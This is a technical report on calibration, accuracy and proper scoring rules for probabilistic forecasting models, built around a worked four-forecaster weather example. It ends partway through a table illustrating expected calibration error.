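# Reliability and accuracy in predictive models: calibration, falling back to the prior when unsure, and how to measure each separately

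## What accuracy and reliability mean for a predictive model

A predictive model takes an input, such as air pressure readings, a patient's records or a typed question, and predicts something its user does not yet know. A probabilistic model gives each possible outcome a probability, such as 80% rain and 20% no rain, instead of naming a single outcome. People judge such a model on two properties. Accuracy is how close its stated probabilities are to the real ones. Reliability is whether users can take its stated uncertainty at face value. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other, and a single score such as the share of correct answers often doesn't show which is lacking.

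### The basic quantities

The "real" probabilities form the true conditional distribution of outcomes given the model's input. For a yes-or-no event, p(x) is the true probability of the event when the input is x, and q(x) is the probability the model outputs.

The phrase "given the input" matters because the best possible forecast depends on the evidence used. Masnadi-Shirazi (2013) points out in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* that two forecasters with the same readings share the same best possible forecast, while one who works from air pressure and one who works from water temperature are estimating different probabilities. A 70% chance of rain tomorrow is based on certain evidence, and other evidence may give a different figure.

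We can't observe the true probability p(x) of an event such as rain, only whether the event happened. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, contrast prediction with tasks like sorting a list, where anyone can check whether the output is correct. No one can check a single probability this way, so an evaluator has to look at many forecasts and outcomes together.

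The prior is what one would predict without looking at the input. For a classifier, which assigns cases to classes, it is the base rate of each class. Meteorologists call it climatology. In a town where it rains on half of all days, the prior for rain is 0.5.

Calibration is the most common test of reliability. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, the event happens in a share v of them, for every value v that it uses:

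P(event | q(x) = v) = v

The UK Met Office explained calibration to the public in a passage reproduced in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021). If the office forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not wrong, because it left a 20% chance of a dry day. Over many days with an 80% forecast, though, it should rain on about 80% of them. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Gopalan and Hu note that two calibrated models can also give different forecasts for the same day. One may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%, because they average over different sets of days.

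With more than two possible outcomes, the strict definition applies to the whole list of probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that many researchers test only the probability of the model's top answer, which is a much weaker requirement. For a forecast of a quantity like temperature, the matching idea is coverage, which is how often a stated region, such as a 95% interval, contains the true value.

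### Four forecasters

Suppose a town has two equally common kinds of day, and the morning's weather readings show which kind it is. The true probability of rain is 0.8 on "wet-looking" days and 0.2 on "dry-looking" days, so the base rate is 0.5. Four forecasters see the same readings every morning.

| Forecaster | States on wet-looking days (truth 0.8) | States on dry-looking days (truth 0.2) | Distance from the truth | Hit rate |
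|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 80% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 80% |
| D | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 80% |

The hit rate is the share of cases in which the top answer turns out right. On wet-looking days B, C and D all favour rain, and rain comes 80% of the time. On dry-looking days all three favour no rain, and they are right 80% of the time again. Anyone who counts only correct answers will find the three indistinguishable. (A has no top answer and can only toss a coin, which gives 50%.)

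Yet only B's probabilities match how often it rains. When C's forecast is 0.95, it rains on 80% of days, so C is overconfident, meaning its forecasts are more certain than the outcomes justify. When D's forecast is 0.65, it also rains on 80% of days. D is therefore conservative, a term for forecasts that are no more certain than the outcomes justify, and possibly less. C and D are both off by 0.15 every day, but a user who dislikes nasty surprises would still much prefer D.

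A gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day, and it rains on half of all days, so A is perfectly calibrated. It is also the least accurate of the four, and its forecasts give the townspeople no information beyond the base rate. A lacks discrimination, the ability to separate cases that turn out differently. A proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true belief, ranks B ahead of A, C and D.

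*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting days into bins and labelling each bin. B, C and D sort the days identically and differ only in their labels. Someone with a long enough record of C's forecasts could replace the label "0.95" with "0.80", correct the other label in the same way, and end up with B's forecasts. Relabelling can't improve A's forecasts, because A has only one bin and its label is already correct. Calibration depends only on the labels, while accuracy also depends on how the days are sorted.

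### What other fields call these things

The meanings of "accuracy" and "hit rate" vary between fields. In machine learning, "accuracy" on a benchmark usually means the hit rate as defined above. In meteorology, the verification guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses "accuracy" both for the general agreement between forecast and truth and for the fraction of yes-or-no forecasts that were correct. It uses "hit rate" for the share of actual events that were forecast. In the guide's made-up year of 365 daily forecasts, 82 rainy days were forecast correctly and 23 were missed, with 38 false alarms and 222 correct forecasts of dry weather. The fraction correct is 304 out of 365, or 83%, and the hit rate by the guide's definition is 82 out of 105, or 78%.

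Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, writing about medicine in *Calibration*, use the word "calibration" for "the accuracy of risk estimates", so a doctor who praises a risk model's accuracy may be praising its calibration.

"Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Meteorologists use it as another name for calibration, which is why a chart of stated against observed frequencies is called a reliability diagram. For systems that act on their own, the word can cover far more. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) lists predictable performance as only one requirement for a reliable agent, alongside consistency from run to run, robustness to changed conditions, and safety, meaning limits on how bad failures are. This report uses the word in its narrower sense of calibration.

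### Chance and lack of evidence

A forecast of 50% can reflect either randomness in the outcome or the forecaster's lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give a 50% chance that the coin lands heads and a 50% chance that the word means "head" rather than "tail". They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no practical amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

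Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. It is the spread that remains in the true conditional distribution, so even a forecaster who knows that p(x) is 0.8 cannot be sure whether it will rain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of evidence and concerns how far q(x) may be from p(x). Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace it to a type of model that cannot represent the truth and to having too little data to find the best model of that type.

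A single probability combines uncertainty about the outcome with uncertainty about the estimate itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster is quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another occasion gives 20% as a best guess from scant data. The user can't tell from the numbers alone which estimate is less certain. The difference may not matter if the user has to place one bet now. It matters a great deal if the user can wait, gather more data or hand the case to someone else, because more evidence will make the forecaster more certain of the 20% estimate but won't help with the 50% one.

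Calibration does not reveal the difference either. Foster and Hart describe a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated in the long run, even though the weather there isn't random.

The line between the two kinds also depends on the model and its inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, so what had looked like chance disappears. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a model that tracks more hidden variables can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise. The true conditional distribution is also defined relative to an input, so "chance" is best read as "chance, given the information available to this model".

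Some researchers want to drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two words cannot cover everything people use them for, including the model's own uncertainty, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, the spread in the data, and how well the model performs. Others defend the distinction. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) cite Sale and colleagues, who attribute the alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks rather than to the distinction itself.

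Bickford Smith and colleagues observe that a model's uncertainty is a property of the model and is not guaranteed to match reality. This holds whoever is right about the terms, and it matters more to an evaluator than the dispute does. Only a comparison with outside outcomes can show whether the uncertainty matches reality, so a low figure for "epistemic uncertainty" computed from the model alone still needs to be tested.

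### Where the distinction came from

Weather forecasters worked out most of this first. In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table, reprinted by Silva Filho and colleagues, that grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and showed how often it rained in each group. For example, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time.

Thirty years later, Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) addressed a complaint that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could often score better by "playing the system" than by stating what they believed. Brier proposed a score based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, so that forecasters could not gain by bluffing. A forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them gets a worse score for it, and one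 with no skill at all does best by stating the climatological probabilities, which are the prior. Brier also saw that the usefulness of forecasts depends both on how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies and on how often the forecaster gives probabilities close to zero or one.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1972 how to split Brier's score into parts, one of which measures calibration. The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg gave the general theory in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (1983). They described a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions "can be accepted at face value", and said that one who announces the base rate every day is well calibrated "but clearly useless". They called the quality this forecaster lacks "refinement". One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could generate the second's forecasts from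 the first's using only a randomising device. B is more refined than A because anyone can produce A's forecasts by replacing every 0.8 and 0.2 in B's with 0.5, but nobody can recover B's forecasts from A's.

Foster and Vohra (1998) later showed that calibration is even weaker evidence of expertise. They proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

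### Acting on a forecast

Calibration matters because people act on forecasts. Simeone's lecture notes explain that calibration is distinct from accuracy, since the true conditional distribution and the base rate are both calibrated. They also explain that if a predictor is calibrated, a user who treats its probabilities as true and picks the best action accordingly does as well as anyone can who sees only that predictor's output. The user can also correctly work out in advance how well this policy will do on average.

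In Gopalan and Hu's umbrella example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it, so carrying it minimizes the average loss whenever p is at least 0.1.

Someone who follows forecaster B carries an umbrella every day, because B never puts the chance of rain below 0.2, and loses 0.05 a day on average. Followers of A and D also carry one every day and lose the same amount. C's follower leaves the umbrella at home on dry-looking days, when C puts the chance of rain at 0.05, and gets wet on a fifth of them. That follower loses 0.10 a day on average, twice as much as the others and four times the 0.025 expected from C's probabilities.

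Other forecasters' weaknesses show up when the penalties for wrong decisions change. The table adds two decisions. For moving a party indoors, the penalty is 0.5 for acting needlessly and 0.5 for being caught by rain. For cancelling an outdoor market, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.3. The best policy is to act when the chance of rain exceeds the penalty for acting needlessly.

| Average loss per day when following | A | B | C | D |
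|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella (act from 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Party (act from 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Market (act from 0.7) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

C does harm when precautions require little sacrifice, because its overconfidence leads people to skip them. D does harm when acting requires a large sacrifice, because its probabilities are never high enough to justify cancelling the market. A's followers lose the most, or tie for the most, on the party and the market, though A's probabilities predict their losses exactly. B's followers never do worse than the others', and they can trust it without knowing how it works. Being able to trust it this way matters a lot when the same forecast serves many people with different amounts at stake.

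The harm from poor accuracy or poor calibration depends on how severe it is. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a predictor that always predicts 50% with one that almost always predicts the outcome correctly and with certainty, but in rare cases predicts 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. Any sensible user would choose the second, even though it is miscalibrated.

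Van Calster and colleagues describe a test, on 2 million British patients, of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that differed mainly in calibration. The models discriminated almost equally well. The probability that a model gave a higher risk to a patient who went on to have the disease than to one who did not was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

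## Scoring a model and splitting the score into its parts

The losses from umbrellas, parties and markets depend on who uses the forecast. An evaluator often doesn't know the users, or has too many to consider one by one, and so needs a general measure of forecast quality. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number, and the evaluator averages that number over many cases. Most recent papers treat a lower score as better. Some influential older work does the reverse, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

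### Scores that make honesty the best policy

Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns an average score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while reporting 100% earns 0.80. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) classifies the rule as improper for this reason.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement makes the expected score worse. Write S(q, p) for the expected score of someone who states q when the true probability is p. Then a rule is proper if

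S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every q and p,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of this condition, in 1956.

The two most common strictly proper scores are Brier's and the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

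Brier score = (q − Y)²

Log score = −ln q if the event happens, and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

Machine learning researchers call the second one log loss or cross-entropy, and they train most neural network classifiers by minimizing it. It takes one line for each score to show that honesty is optimal:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Slope of the expected log score, as q changes = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

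In the first line, the forecaster can change only the (q − p)² term, which is zero when q = p. In the second line, the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected score is again lowest at q = p.

The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters maximize their expected hit rate by stating their true belief, but any forecast on the same side of 0.5 as that belief, such as C's or D's, has the same expected hit rate.

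With more than two possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared differences for all of them. Brier's original definition did this for yes-or-no events too, so his score runs from 0 to 2. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that many people now use half of it. Brier scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both papers used the same version.

The log score uses only the probability given to the actual outcome, but on average it still favors the true probabilities. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the first outcome happens, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same score. In the fifth of cases where the second outcome happens, the first forecast gets 1.61 and the second gets 2.30, where lower is better. Silva Filho and colleagues use a similar example to explain that properness is a property of averages over many cases.

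Meteorologists favour the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities such as temperature. The CRPS is the Brier score for the event "the temperature will be at most z", added up over all values of z. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

### Scores for the four forecasters

Averaged over the town's two kinds of day, the forecasters score as follows.

| Forecaster | States (truth 0.8 / 0.2) | Brier score | Log score |
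|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.1825 | 0.640 |
| D | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.1825 | 0.555 |

B ranks first and A last under both scores, but the scores differ on C and D. The Brier score penalizes C's overconfidence and D's hedging equally, because both are off by 0.15 and squaring removes the sign. Under the log score, C does 0.140 worse than B, and D only 0.054 worse.

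Machete (2011) proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that this holds generally. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less certain one gets the better log score. The difference comes from the unexpected outcomes, here the fifth of wet-looking days that stay dry. C gave that outcome a probability of 0.05 and gets a log score of 3.00, while D gave it 0.35 and gets 1.05.

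The log score has no upper limit. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 9.2. The Brier scores for the same two forecasts are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.9998. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, which no later success can offset.

The log score can penalize overconfidence so heavily that an overconfident forecaster scores worse than one with a larger error. A forecaster who states 0.91 and 0.09 in the town is off by 0.11, less than D is. That forecaster has a better Brier score than D (0.172 against 0.1825) but a slightly worse log score (0.557 against 0.555).

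The spherical score is strictly proper, but Machete showed that it favours the more certain of two equally wrong forecasts. The score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, with a minus sign so that lower is better. C gets −0.809 and D gets −0.799, so C scores better.

Three strictly proper scores therefore produce three different results for C and D. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The only result common to all of them is that the true probabilities score best. An evaluator worried about false certainty has good reason to use the log score, but a few very bad cases can dominate it, so it makes sense to report the Brier score as well.

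The Brier score's equal treatment of overestimates and underestimates also doesn't extend to every kind of error. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) showed in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that many proper scores penalize overestimating and underestimating a parameter by different amounts. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Under the quadratic score, the Brier score's counterpart for continuous quantities, a forecaster who states a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.133 worse than one who states the true value, and a forecaster who states 2 scores 0.066 worse. Under distribution shift, when new cases differ from earlier ones, a forecaster who doesn't know which way conditions will move can hedge by leaning towards the error with the smaller penalty.

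### The three parts of the Brier score

The average score doesn't show why a model did badly, but it splits exactly into parts that do. The split needs one new quantity. Among all the cases that received the forecast q, let c be the share in which the event happened over the long run:

c = E[Y | q]

Here E means an average over cases. For C on wet-looking days, q is 0.95 and c is 0.80. A model is calibrated when c = q for every forecast.

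The algebra that proved honesty optimal also gives the first step. For any one input, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and averaging over all inputs gives

E(q − Y)² = E(q − p)² + E[p(1 − p)].

The first term is the squared distance from the truth, a measure of accuracy. To split it further, write q − p as (q − c) + (c − p) and square it:

E(q − p)² = E(q − c)² + E(c − p)² + 2E[(q − c)(c − p)]

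The last term is zero. Within a group of cases that all received the same forecast, q − c is a constant, and c is the average of the true probabilities p, so the differences c − p cancel out. This leaves

**E(q − Y)² = E(q − c)² + E(c − p)² + E[p(1 − p)]**

The first part of the score is the calibration loss, which comes from stated probabilities that differ from observed frequencies. The second is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to cases with different true probabilities. The third is irreducible noise, which remains even when every forecast equals the true probability.

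| Forecaster | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| D | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |

Calibration is therefore one component of accuracy. The calibration loss and the grouping loss add up to the squared distance from the truth, and neither can be negative, so a model whose probabilities are close to the truth must also be close to calibrated. But a model can be well calibrated and still be far from the truth, like A, whose squared distance from the truth is four times C's.

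For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated model gives every patient in a group a 60% risk of cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and 20% of patients in the other do. If the subgroups are equally large, the forecast matches the group's average but differs from the cancer rate in each subgroup by 40 percentage points, so the grouping loss within this group is 0.4² = 0.16.

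*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that grouping loss is most likely to cause bad decisions when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold for acting. Forecaster A fits this pattern. Its followers fell furthest behind B's on the party decision, where the threshold was 0.5, the same as A's forecast.

### Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists usually split the Brier score differently. The American forecaster Frederick Sanders divided it into two parts in 1963, and Murphy's three-part version of 1973 became standard. Murphy compared forecasts with the base rate, which evaluators can estimate from outcomes, instead of with the true probabilities, which they can't see:

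Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is E(q − c)², the calibration loss. The name is confusing because a large value means the forecasts are unreliable. Resolution is E(c − b)², where b is the base rate. It measures how much the observed frequencies for different forecasts differ from the base rate. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), the score of someone who always states the base rate.

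In the town, b is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.25. B, C and D each have a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, and A has a resolution of 0. B's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16, and C's is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

Murphy's uncertainty is larger than the irreducible noise, because it includes everything the morning's readings could explain. Subtracting the resolution from it gives the refinement loss, which is the score left over after removing the calibration loss. The refinement loss is also the sum of the grouping loss and the noise:

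refinement loss = uncertainty − resolution = grouping loss + noise

For A this is 0.25 − 0 = 0.09 + 0.16, and for the other three it is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0 + 0.16. A low refinement loss corresponds to what DeGroot and Fienberg called a more refined forecaster. The terms are not settled, and Silva Filho and colleagues list "sharpness" and "resolution" as older names for the refinement loss.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different places hard to compare. In a desert town where it rains on 5% of days, someone who states 5% every day gets a Brier score of 0.0475. That is far better than B's 0.16, although B has skill and the desert forecaster has none.

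*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gives a much simpler way to calculate Murphy's terms, using only three average scores: one for the forecasts as issued, one after replacing each forecast with how often the event occurred when that forecast was issued, and one for a simple reference forecast such as the base rate.

- Reliability is the issued forecasts' score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score.
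- Resolution is the reference forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecasts' score.
- Uncertainty is the reference forecast's score.

The method works for other scores and other reference forecasts. Siegert applied it to predictions of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using the CRPS. Recalibration improved the predictions' score only from 0.138 to 0.136 kelvin, so they had little calibration loss. Their resolution was 0.079 kelvin when measured against the long-run distribution of summer temperatures. But Europe was warming, so a forecast based on the previous summer was more accurate than the long-run distribution. With that forecast as the reference, the resolution fell to 0.043 kelvin. Siegert recommends using a reference forecast that people would fall back on if the model were unavailable, since a weak reference makes the model look more useful than it is.

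### Every proper score splits in the same way

Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes, not only the Brier score, divides into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. DeGroot and Fienberg had a similar result for yes-or-no events.

The proof uses two quantities that come with any proper score. The entropy e(p) = S(p, p) is the expected score of someone who states the true probability. The divergence d(q, p) = S(q, p) − S(p, p) is how much worse someone does by stating q instead. It is never negative for a proper score, which is just what "proper" means. Kull and Flach later brought in the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. In this notation the three-part identity becomes

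E[score] = E[d(q, c)] + E[d(c, p)] + E[e(p)]

For the Brier score, the divergence is (q − p)² and the entropy is p(1 − p), which gives the earlier formula. For the log score, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), and the entropy is Shannon entropy. Under the log score, the noise in the town is 0.500, A has a grouping loss of 0.193, and C and D have calibration losses of 0.140 and 0.054. B, C and D have the same refinement loss under every proper score, so scores differ over C and D only because they penalize miscalibration differently.

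Bröcker showed that if one calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another, in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, the first has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with ten cases and three classes. The model forecasts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for six cases. The true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for two of these and (0, 0.5, 0.5) for the other four. The forecast therefore doesn't match the class frequencies across the six cases, and it is also the same for cases whose true probabilities differ. The relative size of these two errors depends on the scoring rule.

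| | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Log score | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The calibration loss is nearly three times the grouping loss under the Brier score and about one and a half times the grouping loss under the log score.

### Information levels and what recalibration can repair

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes each part of the score as a gap between two levels of information, and treats calibration as always relative to such a level. Someone who sees only the model's forecast can do no better than state c, while someone who sees the model's whole input can state p. The calibration loss is the gap between the model's forecast and c. The grouping loss is the gap between c and p, which is the value of the information lost when the model reduces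 its input to a forecast.

The chain can continue with information that is not in the input. Suppose the town buys a barometer that splits the wet-looking days into two equally common types, with rain chances of 1 and 0.6. It also splits the dry-looking days into two equally common types, with chances of 0 and 0.4. The average noise falls from 0.16 to 0.12, so 0.04 of the original noise was irreducible only for a forecaster without the barometer.

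Recalibration, the relabelling that turned C's forecasts into B's, can at best turn q into c. This removes the calibration loss and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged, so it does not help A, whose excess loss is all grouping loss. To reduce grouping loss, developers have to change the model so that it keeps more of the information in its input. To reduce the noise, they need better inputs. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) looks for ways to avoid grouping loss from the start and cites earlier advice to "train a new model" when it is large.

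Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked this on artificial data with known true probabilities. Recalibration brought the calibration loss close to zero and left the grouping loss almost unchanged. The grouping loss was much smaller for a model with two input variables instead of one, and rounding a model's forecasts to a few values increased it.

Averaging calibrated models can produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose two forecasters each state either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. When both say 0.25 the event never happens, when both say 0.75 it always does, and when they disagree it happens half the time. Each forecaster is calibrated, but their average isn't, because it is 0.25 in cases where the event never happens. The average still has a better Brier score than either forecaster, 0.156 against 0.1875, because it combines their information, so choosing by calibration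 alone would mean picking a worse forecast. Recalibration could remove the average's calibration loss of 0.031, which would lower its score to 0.125.

### Estimating the parts from data

The identities hold for long-run averages, but an evaluator has only a limited number of forecasts and outcomes. The total score is easy to estimate by averaging. The parts are harder to estimate because c must itself be estimated and p is never observed.

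The grouping loss is the hardest part to measure, because only the sum of the grouping loss and the noise, called the refinement loss, can be calculated from forecasts and outcomes alone. For example, suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day. If each day really has a 50% chance, the model's loss is all noise. If half the days are certain to be wet and the rest certain to be dry, the loss is all grouping loss, but it still rains on about half the days. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 could therefore belong to a perfect model of a noisy problem or to a poor model of a nearly predictable one.

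Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the inputs to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases with the same forecast into regions according to their inputs and compare how often the event happens in each. If the forecast is 0.7 but the frequencies in two equally large regions are 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among those cases is at least 0.01. It may be larger because true probabilities can still vary within a region. They found grouping loss in pre-trained image and language models, notably under distribution shift.

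Calculating the calibration loss and the refinement loss requires only c, but even c is hard to estimate when a model almost never states the same probability twice. If every forecast is unique, each "observed frequency" comes from a single case and is either 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecasts then look perfect, and the whole score looks like calibration loss. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) show this in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, using forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The forecasts had a mean CRPS of 0.75. The direct extension of Murphy's method gave a calibration loss of 0.75, the entire score, while three other methods gave 0.18, 0.16 and 0.08.

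The usual solution is to sort similar forecasts into bins, which introduces biases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that merging different forecasts into one bin hides some of the calibration loss and inflates the grouping loss. Chance variation in small bins raises the estimated calibration loss. Siegert adds that the binned parts generally don't sum to the original score, because they are calculated as if each forecast were its bin's average. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that the standard calculation from a sample overestimates how good the forecasts could become after recalibration.

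Several recent papers estimate the parts without bins. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) smooths over neighbouring forecasts instead. It also shows that if a method converges on the correct value of either the calibration loss or the refinement loss, the other can be found by subtracting that estimate from the total score, which is the sum of the two and is easy to estimate.

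Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use recalibration itself as the measuring instrument. They prove that, for any proper score,

refinement loss = the model's score after the best possible recalibration

calibration loss = the model's score now − its score after the best possible recalibration

An evaluator can estimate the calibration loss by fitting a recalibration method and measuring how much the score improves. This also works with many classes, where binning is impractical because the number of bins needed grows too quickly.

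The estimate depends on the recalibration method, because a flexible method can overfit the data and a rigid one can miss some of the miscalibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) deals with overfitting by fitting the recalibration on some cases and measuring the improvement on others. No method can beat the best possible recalibration on average, so the estimated calibration loss is on average no higher than the true one. The paper also extends the approach to other measures of miscalibration, such as the average absolute gap between q and c, and proves that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

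Recalibration learned from limited data can also worsen a model's score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado recalibrated several models on GermanCredit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, and scored them on held-out cases. The log score improved from 0.73 to 0.55 for a logistic regression, but worsened from 0.52 to 0.63 for a random forest and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the average of the two models. The theorem that recalibration can't hurt applies to the best possible relabelling, and these models were recalibrated using only an estimate of it.

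Splitting the score can change how developers train a model as well as how they judge it. Training usually passes over the same data many times, and developers often keep the version with the best score on a separate validation set. Berta and colleagues (2025) found that the calibration loss and the refinement loss reach their lowest points at different times. Late in training, a neural network may still be getting better at telling cases apart while its probabilities become overconfident. When this happens, the version with the best total score has neither the lowest calibration loss nor the lowest refinement loss.

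They recommend choosing the version with the lowest estimated refinement loss and then recalibrating it. They estimate that loss with the validation score after temperature scaling, a recalibration method that adjusts a model's overall confidence with a single number. On image classification, this produced better final log scores than choosing by the unadjusted score and then recalibrating. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results on smaller datasets were noisier and less clear.

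## Measuring calibration error and testing whether it is real

Even a perfectly calibrated model's stated probabilities differ somewhat from observed frequencies on any finite test set. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the gap and test whether chance could have produced it. The most popular measure of calibration error is biased upwards, depends on how the evaluator groups the forecasts, and can jump when the forecasts barely change. Researchers have proposed several replacements, but each has limits.

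### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Evaluators usually start with a reliability diagram. They sort the cases into bins by stated probability and plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie close to the diagonal. In the town with two kinds of day, overconfident C's points, at (0.05, 0.20) and (0.95, 0.80), form a line flatter than the diagonal. D's points, at (0.35, 0.20) and (0.65, 0.80), form a steeper one. A has a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

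Silva Filho and colleagues warn against plotting each point at the centre of its bin instead of at the average forecast, because doing so can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated by up to half the width of a bin. Bins can have equal widths, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of cases. Some equal-width bins may be almost empty, so it helps to show a histogram of the forecasts under the diagram.

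The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − q_b|

Here N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, q_b is their average forecast, and y_b is the share of them in which the event happened. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases.

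| Bin | Cases | Average forecast | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
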